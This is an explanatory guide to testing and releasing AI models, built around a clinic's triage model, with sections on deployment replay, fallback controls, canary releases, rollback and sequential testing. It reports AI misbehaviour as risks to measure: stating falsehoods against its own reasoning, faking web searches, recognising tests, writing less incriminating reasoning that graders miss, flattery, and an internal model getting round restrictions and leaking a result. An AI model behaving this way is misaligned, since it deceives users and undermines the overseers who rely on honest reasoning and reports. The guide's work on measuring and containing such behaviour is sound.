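| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful at a release gate. The last two got the direction of change wrong, and the fourth was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, including those made in hindsight for earlier versions. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7.

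Replay did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the live rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

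That comparison is small and somewhat favors replay. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so gave no prediction. Without those cases, replay scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven out of ten. With small changes included, replay scores 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts 16 of 27.

A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, would have been about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight. Replay is still worth having because a release gate exists mainly to catch large changes, but a team can't tell in advance which of replay's forecasts will be badly wrong.

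Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations, where the simulated and live rates should have matched. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The clinic can use the same check. If the incumbent misses 7% of noisy urgent messages in live use but 3% of the same messages in replay, something is wrong with the replay.

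OpenAI says the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unfamiliar behaviour is harder than counting a known one. The audit would have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but the fault was fairly common and the researchers ran this check in hindsight.

Replay also helps with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was 99% to 100%.

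A team with no traffic of its own can replay public conversations, but the estimates are less accurate. The researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat replays also predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might help an outside auditor compare models, but it is too weak to justify a release.

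### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents because a candidate that calls real tools can do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the imitating model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

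They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation looks real to a model, but not that it predicts failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in simulation were only just within the error bars of its real rates.

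OpenAI has since used such a simulation in the release of GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a run on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of that drop could come from the measurement. The same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reading that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. Before relying on such a comparison, a team should have people check a sample of each model's unflagged tasks to see whether the grader misses more from one model than the other.

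## Releasing with fallback controls

The clinic may be able to release the candidate without waiting 43 days for its shadow run to end. Only the noisy messages are still in doubt. If software can recognise most of them, a fallback control can send those messages elsewhere before the candidate's choice takes effect.

### Fallbacks and triggers

A fallback control needs a trigger, which picks out the cases that the model shouldn't decide, and a fallback, which handles them.

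| Fallback | What it could mean at the clinic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A nurse sorts the message | Staff can read only so many messages, and they make mistakes too |
| Older model | The incumbent sorts the message | It often fails on the same cases |
| Fixed rule | Every unreadable scan goes to the urgent queue | It ignores everything else about the case |
| Refusal to answer | The software asks the patient to send the message again | The patient may not try again |

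A common trigger for fallback is low confidence. In *Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments*, Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian (2019) proposed using a new model's prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the older model's prediction otherwise. The team starts with a high threshold and lowers it as they see how the new model affects the business. The paper also proposed sending inputs unlike any in the past to an older model or a case worker.

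Low confidence is a useful trigger for a fallback only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong, and accuracy alone doesn't show that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. At the clinic, that difference would mean reviewing 480 more messages a day.

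Missing data and service failures are easier to detect. Trustly, a payments company, has to check for fraud even when a customer's bank fails to supply data. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's layers of fallback. If some of the data is missing or corrupted, a model trained without that data takes over. If the main model is down or slow, the software can retry it. With 300 milliseconds in total and 100 for each attempt, it has time for two retries. If everything else fails, a small model built into the main application makes the decision.

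These fallbacks perform worse than the main model. On a measure of how well a model finds fraud without raising false alarms, the largest loss was about 9% for the models trained without some of the data and 58% for the last resort. But fewer than one case in ten million reaches the last resort, and Trustly can measure each fallback model's performance before it needs that model. A team can't prepare for every combination of failures, because the number of possible fallback models grows from six with three groups of data to 1,022 with ten. Polleti and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only a few that perform well.

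A model can also go wrong while still answering on time and in the right format. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation and recommends a trigger based on correctness. The clinic could test the candidate each day on some messages with known answers and send more work to staff if its accuracy falls below a set level.

Anthropic used a fallback to release Claude Fable 5, a model it might otherwise have held back. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system initially sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, because answers to some of them could help a person make a weapon. Waiting for a more precise trigger for the fallback would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company narrowed the trigger, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

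OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which requests that look like risky cybersecurity work may go to the older GPT-5.2. Both companies are guarding against misuse rather than the model's mistakes, but the clinic can also start with a broad trigger and narrow it as evidence comes in. The clinic should tell staff which system sorted each message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a notice and a label that do this for users. It also describes requests that are refused without a fallback because they try to extract the model's reasoning.

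### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how a model performs when it hands over some of its cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, give the example of a system that answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 wrong:

**coverage = 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 60%**

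**selective risk = 30 ÷ 6,000 = 0.5%**

These figures would meet requirements of at least 55% coverage and at most 0.6% risk, but not a risk limit of 0.2%. Yu and colleagues add that the team should set the thresholds before the test and allow for sampling error. The 95% Wilson interval for 30 errors in 6,000 is 0.35% to 0.71%, which includes 0.6%, so the result is undecided at that limit under the three-way rule.

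Selective risk leaves out the other 4,000 requests. If people answered those and got 2% wrong, they would add 80 errors, and the whole system would make 110 errors in 10,000 requests, or 1.1%. Yu and colleagues point out that a system can also achieve a low selective risk by handing over nearly every request.

The same problem affects published test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted its refusals as failures. If the higher score covers only the questions it answered, the model answered about 60% of the set. On a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the tasks diverted to an older model had a pass rate of 17.6%. Customers get the combined result, 22.0%.

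### What the clinic needs to show

Before releasing with a fallback control, a team needs evidence that the trigger catches enough of the bad cases, that the fallback handles them well, and that the fallback has enough capacity for them. The whole system must also meet the limit when the fallback's own mistakes are counted.

Suppose the clinic builds a detector that recognises 70% of noisy messages and sends them to staff, who miss 2% of the urgent ones. The candidate sorts the rest and misses 10%:

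**noisy miss rate = share caught × staff miss rate + (1 − share caught) × candidate's miss rate**

**0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%**

The candidate's true miss rate could be as high as 13.9%, the upper end of its interval from the offline test. Even then, the noisy group's rate would be 5.6%, below the 8% limit. The table shows how this result depends on the detector.

| Share of noisy messages caught | Noisy miss rate if the candidate misses 10% | If the candidate misses 13.9% |
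|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | Just under 8.0% |
| 70% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The detector therefore has to catch about half of the noisy messages for the limit to hold even at the pessimistic end of the range. If the fallback were the incumbent, which misses 7% of noisy messages, the detector would have to catch about 86% of them.

This calculation assumes the detector is as likely to catch noisy messages the candidate would miss as it is to catch other noisy messages. The clinic can check this by running the whole system on the 300 noisy urgent messages from its offline test. The clinic must finish building the detector first, because tuning the detector on those messages would make it look better than it is.

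The candidate missed 30 of the 300 messages when it worked alone. Suppose the detector catches 210 of the 300, including 21 of those 30, and staff miss four of the 210. The system then misses 13 messages, nine through the candidate and four through staff. That is 4.3%, with an interval of 2.5% to 7.3%, so the system passes. The result for the candidate alone was undecided on the same 300 messages, so evidence too weak for unassisted release can support release with a fallback. If the detector had caught only 12 of the 30, the system would have missed 22 messages, with an interval of 4.9% to 10.9%, and the result would have been undecided.

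The system's miss rate must also be no more than one point above that of the incumbent, which missed 21 of the same messages. If the system and the incumbent missed five messages in common, the system's miss rate is 2.7 points lower, with an interval from 5.9 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The upper end is within the one-point margin, so the system passes this test too.

The control does not help patients whose noisy messages the detector fails to flag. The candidate still misses 10% of the urgent messages among these, and the noisy-message group as a whole passes only because staff do much better on the flagged messages.

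### The cost of review

The detector also makes mistakes on clean messages. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, the daily workload is:

**0.7 × 1,000 noisy + 0.05 × 4,000 clean = 900 messages**

The candidate's coverage is therefore 82%. At half a minute per message, staff need 7.5 hours a day to handle the other 18%. With this fallback, the clinic misses about 4.0 urgent messages a day, compared with 5.2 if the candidate worked alone and 6.2 under the incumbent. The clinic values one prevented miss at ten hours of staff time, so preventing 1.2 more misses a day than the candidate alone is worth 12 hours, which exceeds the 7.5 hours staff spend.

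On their own, the 200 false alarms take 100 minutes and prevent about 0.08 misses, which is worth only 48 minutes, so the clinic should try to make the detector more precise. It can measure the false-alarm rate quickly, because one day in shadow mode provides about 4,000 clean messages, enough to estimate a 5% rate to within 0.7 percentage points.

### How well people catch a model's mistakes

The 2% figure for staff is the easiest part of the calculation to get wrong, because people do worse when a computer gives them a wrong suggestion, an effect called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists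 and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, so these were not ordinary working conditions.

Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

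If the clinic's staff see the candidate's choice and correct only half of its misses, they would miss 5% of the noisy urgent messages sent to them instead of 2%, and the group's miss rate would be 6.5%. At the pessimistic end of the candidate's interval, the group's rate would be 9.0%, over the limit. So whether the system passes may depend on whether staff can see the candidate's choice.

The simplest protection is for staff to sort each message before they see the AI's choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies, and also recommends keeping workloads low enough for people to think and checking a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Hiding the AI's choice has a drawback, because good advice helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct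 AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

If reviewers must see the model's answer, a warning about the particular case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 72-physician trial in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

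Human review can still be very effective. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The clinic's staff could similarly overlook a missing second page in a scan, so the clinic's test of staff should include messages with incomplete scans.

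Weak review can leave as many errors uncorrected as weak detection. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in US food-assistance payments for people to correct. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect and people corrected 80% of those, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors. Swapping the two percentages gave the same result, because people still corrected 48% of the detectable errors. When ordinary review of unflagged cases continued, 24 or 25 jurisdictions reached the target. The clinic's staff should likewise read a random sample of the messages that the detector lets through, which would also show whether the detector is getting worse.

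### When the fallback itself fails

Instead of building a detector, a team might give the model an extra option, such as "send to staff". Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such an option correctly in *Lost in the Fallback*. They studied typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list instead of writing text. Four small models sorted questions using 15 named categories and a fallback called "Other". The models saw each question with two lists, one that included the question's category and one that put that category under "Other", so that the fallback became the right choice.

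One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 questions in a separate task. On those questions, it chose the right option 97.9% of the time when the category was on the list, but 23.1% of the time when the right option was "Other". Across all 500 questions, it correctly chose "Other" 22.6% of the time when the instructions defined "Other" as everything outside the named categories, and 59.4% of the time when they listed what it included.

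Giving the model the right category didn't solve the problem. When another model, JevK5, was given the category of each question, it made no mistakes with the named options but still chose "Other" correctly only 14.8% of the time under the first wording. The best model, Kev, chose it correctly 74% to 98% of the time across three sets of questions without that help. Because results vary this much between models, a team has to test its own.

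The test must include cases that belong in the fallback. Xie and colleagues found that renaming the fallback from "Other" to "None" cut one model's needless fallbacks from 10.2% to 6.3%, but the share of questions it sorted correctly with both lists also fell, from 43.8% to 22.7%.

Keeping the fallback rule out of the model may be safer. When Intern-Decision only named the category and ordinary code decided whether that category came under "Other", the share of questions it got right with both lists rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. At the clinic, the detector should label a message as noisy, and fixed code should send it to staff.

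A fallback can also fail because nobody is available to do the work. Shelby argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People must be on duty, still know how to do the job without the AI, and practise it often enough to stay competent. Shelby's example is a company that introduces an AI customer assistant and keeps its call centre as the fallback. If the assistant succeeds, the company is tempted to cut the call centre until it can no longer take over. Shelby argues this point rather than measuring it, but Waymo's robotaxis are a real case of a fallback with too little capacity.

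On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had designed the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. The company told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software, according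 to Fortune (2025).

Handling the average workload had not prepared Waymo for this, because one event triggered the fallback in many cars at once. The clinic could have the same problem. One nurse working eight hours can sort 960 flagged messages, barely more than the 900 expected each day. If a new app raised the noisy share of all messages from 20% to 35%, the detector would flag about 1,390 a day. About 430 of those would go unsorted, including nearly nine urgent ones, which is more than the incumbent misses in a day.

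The clinic should therefore test the fallback with a surge of messages before release, and decide what to do when the queue gets too long. It could call in a second nurse or send the extra messages to the incumbent, which sorts messages immediately but misses 7% of noisy urgent ones.

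## Limited release and rollback

In the offline test, the clinic's candidate missed 4.0% of clean urgent messages, and the system with its fallback control missed 4.3% of noisy urgent messages. The clinic can now let the system act on real messages, starting with a small share. A limited release shows how patients and staff respond, which shadow mode can't show, and it reduces the damage if the tests missed a serious fault.

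### Share, comparison and waiting time

A limited release goes through increasing shares of traffic, with a wait at each step. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes steps of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. At 1%, a team looks only for obvious harm, such as five times as many crashes, and waits a few hours to a day. Smaller effects show up only at the larger steps. The clinic could use the same shares:

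| Share of messages | Urgent messages a day | What the clinic can learn | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Whether every message reaches a queue and the right patient's record | 1 day |
| 10% | 10 | Whether the miss rate is far above the expected 4% | About a week |
| 50% | 50, including 10 noisy | Whether noisy messages do worse, and whether staff can keep up with the fallback queue | At least a week, to include a weekend |
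| 100% | 100 | Slower effects, such as staff starting to skim the urgent queue | 2 weeks with the old sorter on standby |

Waiting times that suit ordinary software are often too short to test a model on rare cases. *Continuous Deployment for AI Models*, a practitioner's guide by Pan, gives 3–10% of traffic for 24–72 hours as typical. At 10% of traffic for 24 hours, the clinic's model would receive about ten urgent messages. If its true miss rate were 12%, it would have a 28% chance of missing none of them.

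Waiting also helps only if someone is looking for problems, as Brooker (2022) points out in a post on software deployment. Error rates and response times may not reveal a drop in quality, so at the 10% step the clinic's nurses read all 500 of the system's daily messages, which takes about four hours a day.

The comparison group should run at the same time as the candidate. Google's *Canarying Releases* advises against comparing a service before and after a change, because a Monday release would compare a working day with a weekend. At the clinic, the other 90% of messages stay with the incumbent, and nurses label a random sample of them. The clinic should randomly assign patients, rather than individual messages, to the two systems. Otherwise, when the candidate mishandles a message and the patient writes again, the second message might go to the incumbent.

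The team has to keep the two groups' results separate. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by just one percentage point. The clinic still needs its fixed 8% limit because the two groups share the same staff. If the candidate raised so many false alarms that nurses started to skim, patients in both groups would suffer and the comparison might show no difference.

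Some triggers should stop the release automatically. The clinic's software can return all messages to the incumbent if the candidate stops answering or if the number of messages received doesn't match the number queued. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, because staff learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Pan recommends an investigation when one measure crosses its threshold and an automatic rollback when two do, but the clinic should stop after one confirmed critical failure. Any nurse on duty should be able to pause the release without proving that something is wrong.

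Limited releases do not catch every problem, so the team also needs a rollback that works after full release. The navigation company Waze estimates that limited releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

### What a team must prove before relying on rollback

Rollback is possible only while the old version is still available. AWS's system for updating AI models shuts down the old servers once the new ones have run for a set period without an alarm. After that, going back requires a new deployment. If a team rents its model, the supplier may also retire the old version, often with 90 days' notice or less, according to Pan.

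The old version must also be able to read whatever the new one has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says the most common obstacle to rollback at Amazon is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing its files, the old version can't read them. The clinic would have this problem if the candidate introduced a label, such as "call today", that the old sorter and its queues didn't recognise.

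Amazon's solution is to make such a change in two releases. The clinic would first update every part of the old system to read the new label but not yet write it. After a few days without trouble, it would release the candidate that writes the label. The clinic could then safely undo the second release, but it could no longer safely undo both.

Rollback can fail, as it did about a fifth of the time in the robot study, so the team should rehearse the switch on a realistic copy of the system. Amazon's engineers install the new version on half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then restore the old version in the same stages while simulated traffic continues. They run the old and new versions side by side because some faults appear only then. One such fault went undetected in a test environment with a single server for each service.

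A rehearsal also shows how long the switch takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, partly because it had to keep the service stable. If the clinic needs a day, a bad candidate on full release will handle another 100 urgent messages after the clinic decides to withdraw it.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback changes only what happens to future cases. If the candidate has already sent a patient a wrong reply, the clinic has to find that patient and correct the reply. It also has to reread the messages the candidate filed as routine, up to 500 for each day at 10% of traffic and up to 5,000 at full release. The candidate's log must therefore record every action, and the team should require a person's approval for actions it could not repair, such as deleting a record.

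A company also can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Roetzer made this point about open-source models in a Marketing AI Institute article on the GPT-4o case. The company can remove its own copy and issue a warning, but other people's copies will keep working. It could first offer the model through its own service, where withdrawal is still possible, and publish the weights later. Running the service would not show what people might do by retraining the weights, so the company would need to test for that separately.

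Information is just as hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that posted a research result on a public site despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the result, and six successive record-setting entries in a public competition cited it.

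### Why a daily test raises false alarms

During the 10% step, the clinic will want to check the miss rate every evening. Suppose it uses an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and rolls back at the first alarm. The 5% applies only if the clinic runs the test once. The observed miss rate varies by chance as messages arrive, so each additional check raises the overall chance of an unnecessary rollback.

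Checking results repeatedly makes a false alarm much more likely. With equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five checks and 37% after 100, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Lakens. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests raised a false alarm in about 35% of the surveys, compared with under 5% for a method designed for continual checking.

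Repeated checks also make a lucky pass more likely if the clinic moves on at the first one.

One remedy is to make each check stricter. For ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% per check keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Lakens also describes schemes that require very strong evidence early and less later, which suits a team that mainly wants to watch for surprises. The simplest versions require the team to fix the number of checks in advance.

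### Wald's sequential test

The alternative is a test that the clinic can update after every message. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed one during the Second World War, and the American authorities kept it secret because it needed far fewer observations than ordinary tests, as Lakens recounts. Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The test compares two possible miss rates. The clinic chooses 4%, the rate it expects from its offline test, and 12%, which is well over its limit. A miss is three times as likely if the true rate is 12%. A correctly sorted urgent message is slightly less likely:

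**factor for a miss = 12% ÷ 4% = 3**

**factor for a catch = 88% ÷ 96% ≈ 0.917**

The clinic starts at 1 and, after each urgent message, multiplies by the factor for that message's outcome. The result, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the whole record is under a 12% miss rate than under a 4% one. The clinic rolls back if the ratio reaches an upper threshold and moves to the next step if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, it continues the current step.

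The error rates that the clinic will accept, here 5% each way, determine where the lines go. If the upper line is at 19, every record that ends there is at least 19 times as probable for a bad model as for a good one. A bad model's record should end there 95% of the time, so a good model's record can end there at most 95% ÷ 19 = 5% of the time. By the same argument, the lower line is at 1/19.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each miss then adds ln 3 = 1.099 to a running score, each catch subtracts 0.087, and the lines are at plus and minus ln 19 = 2.944. The average change per message is:

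**bad model: 0.12 × 1.099 − 0.88 × 0.087 = +0.0553**

**good model: 0.04 × 1.099 − 0.96 × 0.087 = −0.0396**

A bad model's score ends near +2.944 in 95% of tests and near −2.944 in the rest, so its average final score is 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.65. A good model's average is −2.65. Dividing by the change per message gives the average length of the test:

**bad model: 2.65 ÷ 0.0553 ≈ 48 urgent messages, or about five days**

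**good model: 2.65 ÷ 0.0396 ≈ 67 urgent messages, or about a week**

These figures are slightly too low because the last miss usually takes the score past the upper line instead of exactly to it. The corrected averages are about 55 and 70. A single fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 118 messages, or 12 days.

Staff don't need to calculate anything during the release, because the clinic can print the stopping points in advance:

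| Misses so far | Roll back if the latest miss came by urgent message number | Move on when the total reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 34 |
| 1 | – | 48 |
| 2 | – | 62 |
| 3 | 7 | 75 |
| 4 | 20 | 89 |
| 5 | 34 | 102 |
| 6 | 47 | 116 |

The sequential test is meant to catch a model that does much worse on live messages than it did offline. Passing it doesn't prove that the candidate's miss rate is within the 8% limit, since a model with a true miss rate of exactly 8% would pass about 40% of the time. The evidence for the limit still has to come from the larger offline test.

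The 10% step also provides little evidence about noisy messages, because it includes only two noisy urgent ones a day. A separate test for that group would take about 24 days to detect a bad candidate at this step, but about five days at the 50% step, so the clinic waits until then to check the group.

After the test ends, the clinic may want to keep monitoring the model. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) distinguishes Wald's test, which has a particular stopping rule, from newer methods that remain valid whenever the team decides to stop. Switching to a newer method requires only a small change for the clinic. If it raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio reaches 20, a model with a 4% miss rate has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering one, however long the monitoring lasts. These methods need more evidence to reach the same conclusion. When Molitor and colleagues reanalysed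 a survey of attitudes to asylum seekers, they detected 24 of 27 effects with ordinary intervals and 20 with their own.

Sequential tests can be very fast when there is enough traffic. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two faulty updates to Netflix's software. The paper's method detected a playback failure in 11 seconds and slower video starts in 65 seconds, while the company's previous tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The clinic can't detect failures that quickly, because a nurse has to recognise a missed urgent message.

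### The harm done during the test

If the candidate misses 12% of urgent messages and the incumbent misses 6.2%, the candidate misses 5.8 more per 100 urgent messages, or about 2.8 more over 48. The clinic earlier estimated the harm of each miss at ten hours of staff time, so the extra harm is equivalent to about 28 hours.

A larger share would reach 48 messages sooner, so if the clinic learned of every miss at once, the harm would be the same at any share. But results arrive late, and the candidate keeps working in the meantime:

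| Share of messages | Time to reach 48 urgent messages | Extra misses if results are immediate | If results take a day | If results take a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 days | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 1 day | 2.8 | 5.7 | 23 |
| 100% | Half a day | 2.8 | 8.6 | 43 |

Limiting the release to a small share is therefore most valuable when failures take a long time to detect. Daily reading by nurses also reduces the harm from each miss, because the patient waits less than a day rather than until somebody complains.

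### Three withdrawals

Three accounts by AI companies show how withdrawals work in practice. The first is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse for some users in August and September 2025. The third covers OpenAI's internal model, which could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got round restrictions during its tasks.

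| | GPT-4o update | Claude faults | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | All ChatGPT users within two days | At the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model | Limited use inside OpenAI |
| First sign of trouble | Testers' unease before release | Users' complaints | Behaviour observed during monitored use |
| Response | Changed instructions, then full rollback | Fixes and rollbacks | Paused access |
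| Time from release to reversal | About four days | 8 to 30 days until the first fix or rollback for each fault | Not published |

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small number of users first, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also been added as a new signal in the update's training, and the trial measured the same kind of ratings. A longer trial with those measures might have looked just as good. According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that each seemed beneficial may have together caused the flattery, so a team should test the exact combination of changes it plans to release.

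The speed of the release exposed more people to the mistake. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the release to 1% of them for a week would have exposed about five million, though OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the problem with fewer people reporting it.

Anthropic's faults were in the software and servers that run its models. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server. When it began on 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, too few to change an overall average much. A routine change on 29 August then sent many more requests to those servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

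Anthropic had run evaluations and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three faults overlapped, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

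Those measures did not prevent a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that made the tool worse, which the company reversed or fixed after 34, 15 and 4 days. One of them, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic now plans waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

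The long-running model did the least damage to outsiders relative to how serious its behaviour was, mainly because few people had access to it. OpenAI's existing evaluations, which were designed for shorter tasks, had also missed the behaviour. The company's safety controls often judged each action separately, even though a series of acceptable actions could lead to an unacceptable result.

### When to roll back on suspicion

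Anthropic rolled back one change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault on that model. It had confirmed the fault on a smaller model and knew that Sonnet 4 ran the same code. Suspicion was enough to justify the rollback because reverting had little downside and proving the fault might have taken weeks.

The clinic can estimate how much suspicion it needs. On full release, a good candidate prevents 2.2 misses a day compared with the incumbent, and a bad one adds 5.8. Rolling back is better when the chance that the candidate is bad exceeds:

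**benefit if good ÷ (benefit if good + harm if bad) = 2.2 ÷ (2.2 + 5.8) ≈ 28%**

Suppose the clinic put the chance of a bad candidate at 10% before release, or odds of 1 to 9. If the candidate then misses three of its first 20 urgent messages, the likelihood ratio is about 6. The odds become roughly 6 to 9, a chance of about 40%. That is above the break-even point, although Wald's test would still be inconclusive.

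At that point, the clinic can cut the candidate's share to 10% rather than withdraw it completely. This removes nine-tenths of the daily harm and lets the test continue. At the 10% step, the clinic can carry on, because each further day risks only about 0.6 extra misses and brings ten more messages. If the clinic suspects a critical failure, such as a message sent to the wrong patient, it should pause everything until it has checked, because another such failure would do harm it could not repair.

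Unlike a rollback, a quick patch to a model's instructions creates a new, barely tested version. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions was reasonable as a temporary measure, but Anthropic's attempt to shorten answers shows that one line of instructions can do harm.

### When to restrict one group

Restricting the candidate is better than rolling it back when the failures are concentrated in one group, software can recognise that group, and good evidence shows that the candidate handles the other cases well. Suppose the clinic's test reaches its upper line at the 40th urgent message, with five misses among the eight noisy messages and one among the 32 clean ones. The clinic can send all noisy messages to the incumbent and keep the clean ones with the candidate, which missed only 4% of 1,000 clean messages offline. It should start a new sequential test for the clean group, since one miss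 in 32 messages isn't enough evidence to pass.

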